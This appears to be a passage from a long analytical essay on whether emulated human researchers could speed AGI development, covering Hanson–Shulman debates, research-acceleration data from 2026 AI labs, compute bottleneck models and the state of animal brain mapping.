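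AGI would be a long way off only if it were slow to test as well as hard to design. Suppose human researchers would need another century to do the second half of the work, and would spend 1% of that time waiting for tests. Emulations running 1,000 times faster would need 1.1 years. If the work were ten times harder and would take people a millennium, emulations would need 11 years. If 30% of the time were spent waiting, even the century of work would take them 30 years.

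As of 2026, Hanson's forecast that designed AI would be less than halfway to AGI looks badly dated. Less work remains than he assumed, so copied researchers would have less to do, and there may be none left by the time they exist.

### What AI agents have done for AI research

AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, now do a good deal of the research at the companies that develop them. They are the closest existing thing to copied researchers, since a company can run as many as its hardware allows.

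OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reported that by mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of running time each) for every workday of human labour. OpenAI warned that overall progress would probably not keep up with such figures. As agents take over the tasks they do well, the tasks they do badly take up more of the researchers' time and start to determine the pace. Computing power also limits progress, and OpenAI thinks it may matter more as other obstacles disappear.

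OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reported that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, up from 23% in March. Success varied a lot by type of task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs finished models.

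In *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous forum user pointed out that, according to OpenAI's charts, researchers' use of agents had grown by about 900% since July and code per person had also risen sharply, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. One would expect this if computing power limited the number of experiments, but it could also mean that researchers had moved to larger ones.

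Expressing the effect of agents as a speed-up makes them easier to compare with emulations. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* does this with a measure called serial labour acceleration. The acceleration is 4 if a company would be equally happy to keep its AI assistance or to trade all of it for technical staff who did everything, from coding to meetings, four times as fast. For the staff, that would be the same as running at a speed-up of 4.

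The best evidence on what such a speed-up does to progress comes from the AI company Anthropic, where METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this.

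Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked backwards from the doubling to the speed-up that must have caused it:

1. A model's capability depends on the computing power that goes into training it and on how efficiently the software uses that power. Researchers improve only the efficiency. For overall progress to double, efficiency has to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the acceleration.
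2. Finding those improvements takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter about equally, labour has to rise by the square of the acceleration, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra's rough figure is 10 times, and Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

Cotra compares doubling the pace of AI progress to putting every researcher in a "time warp bubble" in which ten days pass for every day outside, and doubts that Anthropic could have achieved it by hiring any number of people. A staff of emulations running at ten times human speed would be in such a bubble. If Cotra's reasoning is right, that speed-up would only double the pace of AI progress, and the fivefold speed-up that the 2026 memo allows would fall slightly short of doubling it unless the group also ran many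 more copies.

Even this may overstate labour's contribution. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more computing power. Counting the extra computing power separately brings the share of the acceleration due to AI below 50%.

### Can thinking replace computing power?

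Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which the rate of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. For emulations, with computing power for experiments held constant, the formula gives progress that is 2.4 times faster at a speed-up of 5 and 45 times faster at a speed-up of 1,000. A 20-year software project would then take 8.3 years at the lower speed-up and a little over five months at the higher one.

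The first of these figures is close to the 8.8 years that the waiting-time formula gives with 30% waiting, but the second is far from the six years that formula gives. Under the waiting-time formula, researchers need a fixed amount of experimental work however much they think. Under Greenblatt's, they can always make more progress by thinking harder about fewer results, although each subjective year at a speed-up of 1,000 yields less than a twentieth as much progress as an ordinary research year. Evidence from speed-ups of 5 or 10 is hardly enough to show which formula is more accurate.

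Economists describe the difference with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is below one, labour and computing power are complements, and a shortage of computing power eventually puts a ceiling on progress. In Greenblatt's formula it is exactly one, so there is no ceiling. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated the elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Labour and computing power were substitutes in the baseline model, but complements in a second model that accounted for how large state-of-the-art AI models had become.

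The second model seems closer to the situation of emulated researchers if they need to test changes to the largest models. But none of the four companies increased its labour anything like a thousandfold while its computing power stayed fixed, so both models extrapolate a long way. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes a similar disagreement among experts about AI that improves its own software. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's progress from accelerating further over the next year. That counts against a ceiling just above today's pace but is consistent with one at five or ten times today's pace.

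The five-month figure is also optimistic because human researchers working for 20 years would benefit from 20 years of better and cheaper hardware, while a team that finishes in five months would get only five months of those improvements, unless it could improve the hardware itself. And since ideas get harder to find, a fixed speed-up would produce a burst of progress that then slows down.

### Where the comparison with agents breaks down

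Agents still leave much of the work to people. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a range of tasks that can't easily substitute for one another, some of which only humans can do. The human-only share shrinks as AI improves, but the tasks that remain in it slow the rest of the research.

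AI agents are particularly weak at long tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the length of tasks that agents complete 80% of the time inside AI companies with the length extrapolated from benchmarks. The extrapolated lengths were too long by a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

A good emulation could do the research tasks that now require a human, such as choosing the question, noticing that a result looks wrong and staying with a project for two years, because the person it copies could. Where human judgement limits progress, emulations could therefore do more than the record of AI agents suggests.

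Emulations would help less where computing power is the limit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists possible bottlenecks including human labour and the computing power for experiments, for training and for running the AI workers themselves. Emulations would relieve the shortage of labour, but they would not directly add computing power for experiments or training, and they would make the workers far more expensive to run. The median researcher in OpenAI's November figures used $2,400 worth of AI a day, while one emulation costs $960,000 a day at the memo's central price.

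Agents also become better researchers whenever AI improves, because a new model can replace the old one in the same job. A better model would give an emulation a better assistant but would not make the emulation itself smarter.

Any group that had emulations would presumably have AI agents too, so the emulations would add only what the agents couldn't do. *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* points out that as tools get faster, the human part of the work ends up taking nearly all of the time. Speeding up the people would then greatly shorten the work, even if they did only a small part of it. This benefit would disappear once agents no longer needed people, but by then the group would already have AGI.

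## How emulations could make emulation cheaper

Emulated researchers could work on emulation as well as on AGI. If they found a way to run each copy on half the hardware, the group could run twice as many copies, and the larger workforce could look for further ways to reduce the hardware each copy needs. A group that began with too few emulations to bring AGI much closer might eventually have enough.

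### Shulman's model

Shulman (2008), in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, described this loop with three quantities:

- The stock of knowledge, s, is the number of researcher-years that have gone into improving the design of emulations.
- The hardware base, h, is the amount of computing hardware the group can use.
- The efficiency, e, is the effective number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run.

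The workforce is h × e, and each year it adds that many researcher-years to the stock of knowledge:

ds/dt = h × e(s)

Shulman held h fixed in the short run and left open how efficiency, e, depends on s, the total research done on emulation so far. The simplest choice is a power law, with e proportional to s^p, where p measures how strongly efficiency responds to research. If p is 1, doubling the total research doubles efficiency. If p is 0.5, the total must quadruple to double efficiency.

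Knowledge then grows at a relative rate of h × e/s, which is proportional to s^(p−1). When p is below 1, efficiency keeps rising, but each doubling takes longer than the last. When p is 1, efficiency doubles at regular intervals. When p is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the one before, and the formula reaches infinity on a definite date. Some limit that the formula leaves out would stop this acceleration long before then.

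With a power law, ten times as much hardware makes everything happen ten times sooner, but it can't turn a slowing process into an accelerating one. Shulman wrote that steady doubling needs a different function e(s) for each value of h, and that ten times the hardware would bring an immediate explosion. With a power law, this is true only of doubling at a particular pace.

Yudkowsky thought that extra hardware might do more than this for a self-improving AI, much as adding identical uranium bricks to a pile eventually starts a chain reaction, but he saw very little way to estimate the odds. Size matters for at least an economic reason. He points out that a $1 million innovation that improves every process by 1% is a terrible investment for a $10 million company but a great one for a $1 billion company. Similarly, a group with a lot of hardware can justify looking for savings that a small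 group would ignore.

### A worked example

Suppose that 10,000 researcher-years have gone into emulation by the time the loop starts, which is what 2,000 people would do in five years. The group can run either 1,000 emulated researchers or a million. The table gives the time it would take them to make emulation ten times as efficient:

| p | Extra researcher-years needed | Starting with 1,000 | Starting with a million | Next tenfold gain, for the group that started with a million |
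|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 990,000 | 180 years | 66 days | 1.8 years |
| 1 | 90,000 | 23 years | 8 days | 8 days |
| 2 | 22,000 | 6.8 years | 2.5 days | 19 hours |

At p = 1, knowledge has to rise tenfold, from 10,000 researcher-years to 100,000. A million researchers initially add 100 times the existing stock per year, and this relative growth rate stays constant because the workforce grows in proportion to knowledge. The tenfold rise therefore takes ln(10)/100 years, or about eight days. At p = 0.5, knowledge has to rise a hundredfold, and its relative growth rate falls because the workforce grows more slowly than knowledge does.

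Most of the difference between 180 years and 66 days comes from the size of the starting workforce. Even if the million researchers never used their savings to run more copies, they would reach the tenfold gain in 33 days at p = 1 and in just under a year at p = 0.5. The loop brings the first tenfold gain four or five times sooner, while a starting workforce a thousand times larger brings it a thousand times sooner.

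### What the short times assume

In the example, a million researchers do a thousand times as much useful work as a thousand researchers. If they instead do only about 32 times as much (λ = 0.5), the larger group takes 16 months to reach the first tenfold gain at p = 1 and almost 13 years at p = 0.5. The loop is also weaker, because each saving adds copies that partly repeat one another's work. Steady doubling would require a p of 2.

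Yudkowsky used a 1999 chess game to illustrate how poorly people's abilities can add up. Garry Kasparov played over the internet against a team in which more than 50,000 people took part at least once and about 5,000 voted on a typical move. The team played far better than its best individual members could have, but it lost after four months. Kasparov could read the team's discussions, which weakens the evidence. Yudkowsky also thought that science gains much more from an extra decade than from extra scientists, but blamed this largely on human institutions and on having to explain everything in words. Emulations could copy a skill instead of teaching it, but they would still have to explain their ideas to each other.

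Copies might coordinate well, though they would still share the same blind spots. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* describes evolutionary pressures that favour groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group.

A group could avoid most of this loss by using its savings to run the same researchers faster, but GPUs limit the speed-up to about fivefold.

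Low speed also makes testing slow. With some shortcuts, an emulation might seem healthy at first but become forgetful or unstable after a subjective year. At a speed-up of 5, it would take ten calendar weeks to find out. The group could test a hundred separate shortcuts at once, but it would have to test shortcuts that build on each other one after another. In the eight-day case, researchers running at a speed-up of 5 would live through only six weeks each. At a speed-up of 1,000, a one-year test would take less than nine hours, so testing would cause little delay.

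The power law also lets efficiency improve without limit, which a real emulation could not do. At the 2026 memo's 100 bits per synapse, a whole brain takes up about 2,100 terabytes, and the memo's central case already uses slightly less than that. Researchers who had to keep every synapse could therefore save almost no memory, so they could not run many more copies on the same hardware. If they could distil an emulation to a single chip, there would be room for about four tenfold gains.

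Nobody knows what p would be for emulation. The chip figures that Shulman cited to Patel, a million-fold gain for an 18-fold larger workforce, are encouraging, since they imply a p of nearly 5 if the total stock of research grew by about the same factor as the workforce. But chipmakers had decades to work and started very far from any physical limit, and people improving emulation software might have neither advantage.

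### Why the first affordable emulation matters

The first emulation might be useless for research. In the debate collected by Hanson and Yudkowsky, the economist James Miller suggested that somebody would build one for the prestige, even at a large loss. A group with $300 million could rent off-peak computing, and might get $3 billion worth of hardware for a thousand hours. The emulation might take ten seconds to do one second of thinking. The group would have shown that emulation works, but would still have to hire human engineers to improve it.

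This changes at Shulman's threshold, where an emulated engineer becomes cheaper than a human one. The cheapest way to add an engineer is then to copy one who already knows the project. If the project needs expertise that nobody on the staff has, one emulation can study the subject at high speed, and the group can then copy that emulation.

Shulman argued that a much larger workforce would find plenty to do at this point. A few thousand people, many of them less able than the ones the group would choose to copy, must still have been making good progress to bring the cost down to the level of a wage. This is some evidence that the limit on savings isn't close. But Hanson expected the easy savings to come early and the rest to be much harder to find, so the group might have used up most of the easy ones just to make emulation affordable.

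Crossing the threshold does not by itself enlarge the workforce. At $200 an hour and 2,000 working hours a year, $1 billion a year pays for 2,500 engineers, whether human or emulated. With 2,500 engineers at the start, the first tenfold gain takes nine years at p = 1 and 72 years at p = 0.5. A million researchers would cost $400 billion a year. At the memo's rental price, they would need about 23 million chips, more than half of the world total in the memo's projection for the end of 2026.

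Shulman expected "many millions of copies", but he assumed that a government would hand over a large fraction of the country's server farms. A government could afford the roughly $9 billion it would take to run a million researchers for eight days. An ordinary company would have to start with thousands and grow.

How much hardware a group could rent at short notice depends on the kind it needs. In *[SEQ RERUN] Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, one reader objected to treating hardware as fixed, because a group could buy as much cloud computing as it could afford. Another replied that cutting-edge computation often needs custom machines. Both could be right, because emulations that run on ordinary AI chips could move into rented data centres within days, while emulations that run 1,000 times faster than people would probably need special machines. The group would have only as many of those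 machines as it had built.

The order in which the technologies mature also matters. Hanson thought if scanning and cell models were ready well before computers were cheap enough, emulations would displace human workers gradually as computing costs fell. But if the last breakthrough in modelling came when computing was already very cheap, the group that made it could become enormously rich. If its emulations cost $2 an hour from the start, the same $1 billion a year would run 250,000 researchers, and the first tenfold gain would take about five weeks at p = 1 and under nine months at p = 0.5.

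### What it costs to use your own emulations

Hanson replied that Shulman's post rested on "a basic economic confusion". A firm that can make emulations for less than they sell for earns a profit. The profit makes it wealthier, but not necessarily better at finding new ways to get more wealth. It can invest the money in research, but so can anyone else with money.

Yudkowsky answered that this ignored the use of emulations to make cheaper emulations. He argued that the leader would pay less for its researchers than everyone else, and that its advantage would keep growing.

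Hanson's answer was opportunity cost, which is what someone gives up by using a thing one way instead of another. Suppose an emulation costs the group $50 an hour to run and customers would pay $200 an hour for its work. If the group keeps the emulation for its own research, it spends $50 and gives up $150 of profit, so each hour costs it $200, the same as a rival would pay to rent the emulation. The group is richer than the rival, but its research is no cheaper. Hanson added that if buying from yourself were such an advantage, firms would join into large cooperatives to do it. Instead, conglomerates tend to suffer from bad internal pricing and usually do better when broken up.

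Shulman's reply concerned a period in which only one group knows how to make affordable emulations. That group can turn cash into progress by renting hardware and running its own engineers. It also has a reason to wait before selling, because intellectual property is insecure. A sale could end the group's monopoly and create competition in markets it might have had to itself. Yudkowsky added that many software companies keep their source code private and sell services instead.

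Miller took a position between the two. A dollar would earn more for the leader than for a rival whose emulations were still too expensive. But if investors expected the rival to make a profit in the long run, it could borrow whatever it needed, so the leader would have no financial advantage. Shulman agreed, provided contracts and property stayed secure. Lenders might doubt they could collect from a borrower that had gone through an intelligence explosion.

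Hanson is right that the group gives up revenue when it keeps its emulations for research, but that opportunity cost doesn't measure what rivals can do. In the example, the rival can do research as cheaply as the leader only because the leader, or someone else, is renting out emulations. If nobody is, the rival has to hire people, however much money it can borrow, and there may be only a few thousand with the right skills.

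The group may also lose little revenue at first by keeping emulations for itself. In Hanson's own scenario, it could take months or years to get regulatory approval, work out how to sell emulations and persuade people to accept them. Until then, the group would have few customers to turn away. Even after the market opens, renting out a million workers would push the price below $200 an hour, so keeping back the last few thousand would cost the group much less than $200 an hour for each one.

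The dispute therefore depends mostly on how quickly the savings come compared with how quickly the market opens. If a tenfold gain takes eight days, or even 66, the leader can make it before there is much of a market, and the group keeps the whole advantage. If it takes 16 months or longer, emulations may well be for rent by then, and Hanson's argument applies to most of the research. This is more likely if extra copies add little to the speed of research or if the group has only an ordinary company's budget.

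Yudkowsky later described when the owner of a discovery would sell it and when they would keep it. Stephen King sells each novel to hundreds of thousands of readers because he would gain much less by keeping it to himself. In a world of many similar AI projects, most innovations would be for sale for the same reason. But an owner who could reinvest a discovery very quickly, and gain far more from it than any buyer would pay, would have no reason to sell.

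### Whether savings require understanding

Hanson expected engineers to make emulations several orders of magnitude cheaper to run by trying "multitudes of ways to cut corners" and checking that the emulation stayed sane. In their exchange about this, Yudkowsky found it hard to believe that engineers could do so without understanding the brain's software well enough to write an AI of their own. He argued that proposing to emulate a whole bird is a much weaker claim than saying you could make the emulation hundreds of times more efficient without knowing how it works. In his view, anyone who could make an emulated person a thousand times cheaper to run, without driving that person insane, could also upgrade the person.

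If Yudkowsky is right, a world of cheap but otherwise ordinary emulated people would not last long, and might never exist, because the discoveries that made emulation cheap would also lead to enhanced minds or designed AI.

Hanson replied that the savings were relative to a first emulation that would probably be far more detailed than necessary. Builders who don't know which details matter will include too many. They can test whether a detail matters without knowing how the brain thinks, by leaving it out of a copy, giving the copy and the original the same tasks, and comparing the results.

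The models that Sandberg and Bostrom's specialists favoured span a ten-million-fold range in computing power, so simplifying an emulation could save a great deal of it. If the first emulation used the most detailed of those models and the simplest turned out to be enough, engineers could achieve most of that ten-million-fold reduction by removing unneeded detail.

But a project short of hardware would have tried the simple model first. Computers able to run it would have arrived 35 years earlier, by Sandberg and Bostrom's rule of about five years for each factor of ten. The first emulation is likely to be very wasteful only if hardware is already plentiful when scanning and modelling become good enough. Plentiful hardware also lets the group start with the most researchers, so the conditions for a fast loop tend to occur together.

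Yudkowsky's objection is much stronger once engineers have removed the unnecessary detail. The next step would be to drop or merge synapses that do affect behaviour, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that on a large scale without knowing what those synapses do. Distillation is a partial exception, since engineers could do it without learning how the emulation works. But the product would be an artificial neural network that could do research, and engineers already know how to enlarge and retrain artificial networks. Yudkowsky's conclusion could therefore be right even if engineers made emulation cheaper without understanding how the emulation works.

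In Shulman's model, e counts effective researchers, so doubling each emulated researcher's productivity has the same effect as halving the hardware each one needs. Higher productivity may be better, since a more capable researcher can solve problems that a second copy of the old one could not. Shulman expected the first group to gain roughly another factor of ten in efficiency while also developing "digital nootropics", the software equivalent of drugs that improve thinking. The group could try a change on one copy, test its effects on ability and motives, and go back to a saved version if the change went wrong.

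Hanson thought it would take time to learn to modify human nature substantially. In his scenario, many groups explore larger reorganisations of emulated minds once a thriving market exists. They find a few easy improvements, but further ones are very hard to find.

Trial and error on minds also raises a moral problem. Yudkowsky called Hanson's corner-cutting completely unethical and said that an economist should at least mention when a corporate plan involves torture and murder. Hanson did not think it obviously wrong to experiment on oneself or on an emulation who had volunteered. A group that tried only what its volunteers would accept would have to give up some shortcuts and would probably learn more slowly than one willing to damage and delete copies.

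## Why AGI might arrive before emulation

Emulated researchers can bring AGI closer only if emulation comes first, and AGI could arrive first in two ways. Emulation research could teach AI developers enough about the brain to build brain-like AGI before anyone finishes an emulation. Or the developers of designed AI could reach AGI without learning anything from brains. In 2026 they are much closer to AGI than emulation researchers are to a whole brain emulation.

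### Useful parts before a whole brain

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, sets out the first possibility in the most detail. An emulation that can do research has to reproduce many things, from the electrical signals of neurons to the slow changes in genes and wiring that let a brain learn. Some of these are much easier to measure and model than others, so scientists will master them gradually. Long before they can emulate a person, they will have what the essay calls partial brain emulations, which could be as small as a model of a single neuron that stays accurate over long periods.

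A partial emulation couldn't do a researcher's job, but it might contain some of what makes brains good at learning. AI developers are well placed to find a use for it, because they could enlarge it, retrain it and combine it with their existing AI. The essay mentions Flourish, a company with $500 million in funding, where one neuroscientist has spoken of discovering the brain's "core algorithm".

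An emulation project would find it hard to keep such discoveries to itself. It could work in secret, but it would need a lot of people for many years, and ideas leak when people change jobs. It could try to copy a brain without understanding it, but most proposals for making emulation practical involve working out which details matter. Or it could leave out long-term learning, which is probably what AI developers would most want. The resulting emulation might behave like the original person for about thirty seconds, but according to the essay, it probably wouldn't be much more useful than a language model.

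Machine learning makes it more likely that AGI will arrive first. When emulation researchers can't measure what part of a brain does, they will be tempted to train a substitute for it until the whole model works. Training a model to be useful is easier than training it to work as a human brain does, so the model becomes more capable without becoming much more human. AI developers can then use the same method.

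Bostrom also expected emulation research to advance brain-like AI before it achieved emulation. In *Superintelligence*, he called this relationship a "technology coupling", meaning that progress on one technology tends to lead to the other.

In *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, Katja Grace (2014) compared emulation to picking the lock on a store of advanced nanotechnology. Better lock picks bring no nanotechnology until the lock opens, and then there is a sudden jump. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that learning useful principles from a brain and copying it in detail are more of a continuum. Christiano still thought emulation was unusually likely to cause a big jump if it happened, but somewhat unlikely to happen, because AI would probably progress faster and faster as people learned more from brains. The exception was a world where neuroscience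 remained very poor while imaging and computing became good enough to copy a brain anyway.

### Whether wiring maps help AI

Connectomics, the mapping of which neurons connect to which, may be an exception to the argument about spillover. *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (Byrnes, 2023) argued that the cortex and a few other large regions run general learning algorithms. A map of an adult's cortex mainly records what those algorithms have learned, much as a file of weights does for an AI model. AI developers would be more interested in how the learning works, which a map shows only indirectly. Neuroscientists have also studied the cortex so heavily that a complete map would add little.

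But Byrnes did not think mapping would put emulation ahead of brain-like AGI. A wiring map leaves out the state of each cell's genes, many of the chemical signals between cells, and the glia, which are brain cells other than neurons. Simulating all of this is hopeless, so somebody has to find out which parts matter. Byrnes thought anyone who understood the brain well enough to do that could also build brain-like AGI. If a complete map of a human brain already existed by then, emulation might arrive almost as soon as AGI. It could also take years longer, for example if memories turned out to depend on something the map had missed.

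A commenter on the 2026 essay, who defended connectomics on similar grounds, wrote that simulating a computer chip one transistor at a time is so slow that the fastest modern computer couldn't run the 1972 game Pong in real time. A programmer who understands the game's logic, however, can reproduce it on almost any computer. Hanson makes nearly the opposite comparison when he likens emulation to porting software, which needs no such understanding. If he is wrong and affordable emulation does require understanding the brain, anyone who can build one can probably build brain-like AGI too.

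There is little evidence so far that AI developers have taken much from neuroscience. The essay accepts this, and attributes it to neuroscience not yet having produced much worth taking. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the sceptical memo from 2026, roughly estimates that spending $100 million on emulation research before AGI would bring AGI forward by about a day. That figure is an average over many possible outcomes, most of which involve modest progress, so it is a poor guide to the case the essay considers, a project that came close to success.

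Another commenter thought leaks hardly mattered, because AI companies were improving their models quickly enough without help from brain research. The essay's author replied that the case for emulation assumes human brains can do something important that AI can't. If so, whoever emulates a brain will be the first to put that ability into a computer, and AI developers may be able to copy it. If brains have no such ability, the danger of spillover is smaller, but emulated researchers would also add less to the AI agents that companies already have.

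### The 2011 workshop

According to the report from MIRI's workshop after the 2011 Singularity Summit, brain-like AI was likely to arrive before emulation. A group of experts at the workshop gave a roughly 14% chance of a good outcome if designed AI came before emulation.

The group advised against hastening emulation. Its report called timing the "tiebreaker" because an earlier superintelligence seemed less likely to turn out well. The same reasoning counts against hastening designed AI, as MIRI confirmed when a reader asked.

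Neither the 14% nor the advice deserves much weight. The report describes "many shortcomings" in how the experts' views were gathered, and it presents the advice as a best guess based on what had been considered so far. One reader thought 14% was much too high. Another couldn't see why brain-like AI should come first, because getting from a model neuron to a mind might be as hard as getting from a transistor to AI. Someone replied that evolution has already shaped neurons for building minds, and that living brains are examples of how to put them together.

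The argument about timing has also weakened since 2011. If the memo is even roughly right that $100 million of emulation research brings AGI forward by a day, holding back such research would delay AGI very little. How soon AGI arrives now depends far more on what AI companies do.

### Maps and working models of animal brains

Progress on emulation is easy to overstate, because a complete wiring map can sound like a working copy of a brain. The gap between them is large even in very small animals:

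| Animal | Neurons | Complete wiring map | What working models can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | about 300 | First in 1986, ten worms by 2026 | Crawl, but not learn |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | Female brain in 2024, male nervous system in 2026 | Feed, groom and walk, but not learn |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | In progress | Reproduce some brain activity |
| Mouse | 70 million | None | Reproduce activity in parts of the brain |
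| Human | 86 billion | None | Match broad patterns in brain scans |

Researchers have had a map of the worm's wiring for 40 years, but nobody has emulated a worm. According to the memo, the most advanced model, BAAIWorm, can reproduce basic movements, but its synapses never change and it is not a copy of any particular worm.

Schons, who led the project behind the 2025 report on emulation, writes in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that modellers don't have enough data to set the values in their equations. A map shows which neurons connect, but not exactly how each one responds to its inputs. To find that out, researchers need to record the activity of living neurons. The best recordings cover about half of a worm's neurons while it is held still, and less than a third when it can move freely. Schons points out that small animals can be harder to record than large ones. A crawling worm,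 for example, twists into shapes that no current algorithm can follow.

Maps of the fly brain have improved quickly. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presents the latest one, which Google helped make and which covers a male's brain and central nervous system. Schons describes an earlier model from the University of California, Berkeley, that used a map of a female's brain. When the researchers sent simulated sugar signals to the model's taste neurons, the resulting activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, but they had silenced most of the virtual brain to keep it from interfering.

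In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a model of a fly's brain to a simulated body, which walked and groomed itself. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) notes that the model has no rules for changing its synapses, so it can't form memories.

Lifelike movement is weak evidence that a model works the way the animal does. *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues, 2026) connected a worm's wiring map to a virtual fly's body and trained an artificial neural network to turn the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The virtual fly walked very realistically, despite having the wrong animal's wiring. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) examined the popular online demonstrations that followed the release of the male fly's wiring map, and found that most of those with available source code had no full loop from the senses to movement. One virtual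 fly that played a rhythm game had been trained so heavily on a single track that it made little use of what it saw.

Comparing a model's internal activity with a living animal's is a better test than checking whether the model walks realistically. *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (Xu, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes a model that researchers presented at a neuroscience conference in November. They connected the fly's wiring map to 96 leg muscles and thousands of sensory bristles, then prompted the digital fly to walk left or right. Neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord became active in patterns like those in living flies, and stimulating these neurons made the digital fly turn. However, this evidence concerns one kind of behaviour, and the model used machine learning to fill in what the map left out.

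Zebrafish larvae may soon allow a more thorough test. One team recorded 70,000 neurons in a single fish as it performed tasks, then imaged the same fish's brain to map the wiring. When Schons wrote, the team was still correcting the map and expected to finish in 2026.

A mouse brain is about 500 times larger than a fly brain, and researchers have modelled only parts of it from measured wiring. A whole mouse cortex has been simulated on the supercomputer Fugaku, but the simulation can't have followed one animal's complete wiring, because nobody has mapped that. An American programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028.

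Mapping should get much cheaper, but recording neural activity in large brains remains a serious obstacle. Schons doesn't expect anyone to record every neuron in a mammal's brain in the near term. Modellers would have to infer what each neuron does from its structure and molecules, which Zanichelli and colleagues call an unsolved problem. They also note that the field has no standard test of whether an emulation is faithful. A researcher quoted by MIT's McGovern Institute likewise says scientists don't agree on what would count as "good enough".

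### Comparing the dates

Schons thinks a good emulation of a fly or a larval fish could arrive in three to eight years. If that works, an emulated mouse might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and an emulated human by the late 2040s for tens of billions. Schons calls these dates optimistic and says the human one could easily be 20 to 50 years too early, so a human emulation might arrive anywhere from the late 2040s to the late 2090s.

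The first human emulation might also be useless for research. Schons expects it to combine data from many brains instead of copying one person, so it would lack any one person's training or memories. According to the memo, it probably couldn't even learn, although Schons says any real emulation must include changes in wiring. Copying a skilled researcher would probably take even longer.

Most forecasts put AGI earlier than emulation. The memo predicts AGI within 20 years and probably within five to ten, between 2031 and 2036. The essay on spillover gives an unusually late forecast, with AGI more likely than not to take over 20 years. The commenter who defended connectomics put the chance of it taking that long at not far below 50%.

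Even under the forecast that puts AGI latest, AGI is at least as likely as emulation to come first. That forecast gives a substantial chance that AGI arrives before 2046, when emulation would still be a few years away on Schons's optimistic schedule. Emulation would come first only if AI progress were slow and emulation research also went well.

Recent advances make slow progress towards AGI less plausible. AI agents already do a good deal of AI research, while no whole-brain model of any animal can yet learn as the animal does.

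Forecasts about emulation can change quickly too. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years, and that checking the results by hand would cost $7–21 billion. Schons now thinks the whole map could be done in about five years for $100 million. Google's PATHFINDER software has cut the human checking about 80-fold, and researchers can now expand brain tissue to twenty times its size so that ordinary light microscopes can image it.

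Emulation research gets perhaps tens of millions of dollars a year, according to the memo. A human emulation could arrive sooner if the field received as much money as AI does, but such a small field could not absorb billions quickly. Schons also doubts that AI will speed up the whole process as much as it has sped up checking maps, because much of the work involves handling biological tissue.

### How long emulation would take after AGI

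The memo asks how quickly emulation would follow if AGI arrived tomorrow. It assumes AI good enough to remove every delay except physical ones, so tracing neurons, designing experiments and writing software would take almost no time. Three stages would remain:

1. **Learning how neurons change (3–12 months).** Laboratories would grow neurons, stimulate them and measure their molecules at set times afterwards. Each batch of neurons needs one to three months to mature. One batch to work out the rules and another to check them would take three to six months, and three or four batches would take six to twelve.
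2. **Testing on a mouse (2–4 months).** The project would scan a mouse's brain, emulate it and compare its behaviour with the original's. A mistake in the scan or in the rules would mean another attempt.
3. **Scanning a human (2–4 months).** Nearly all of this time would go on preparing and imaging the tissue.

These stages mostly have to happen in order. They add up to 7 to 20 months, although the memo's most optimistic total is about six months and its realistic estimate is more than a year.

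Completing the human scan so quickly would take a huge amount of equipment. The memo estimates that one microscope, even if faster than any now used for this purpose, would need 16,000 years to image a human brain. Finishing in a year would therefore take 16,000 microscopes and one or two thousand laboratory workers, and finishing in three months would take 64,000 microscopes. The memo puts the cost of the fastest possible programme at about $10 billion. The project would have to build these machines during the first two stages, or the scan would start late.

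The first stage may also take longer than the memo allows. Nobody knows how many measurements the rules require, and small errors could matter a lot. The memo compares an emulation with slightly wrong rules to a person on long-term medication, who is recognisable but whose moods and learning have changed. Such faults might not show up in a few months of tests on a mouse. Because the scan destroys the brain, a project that failed to record an important molecule could not go back and measure it.

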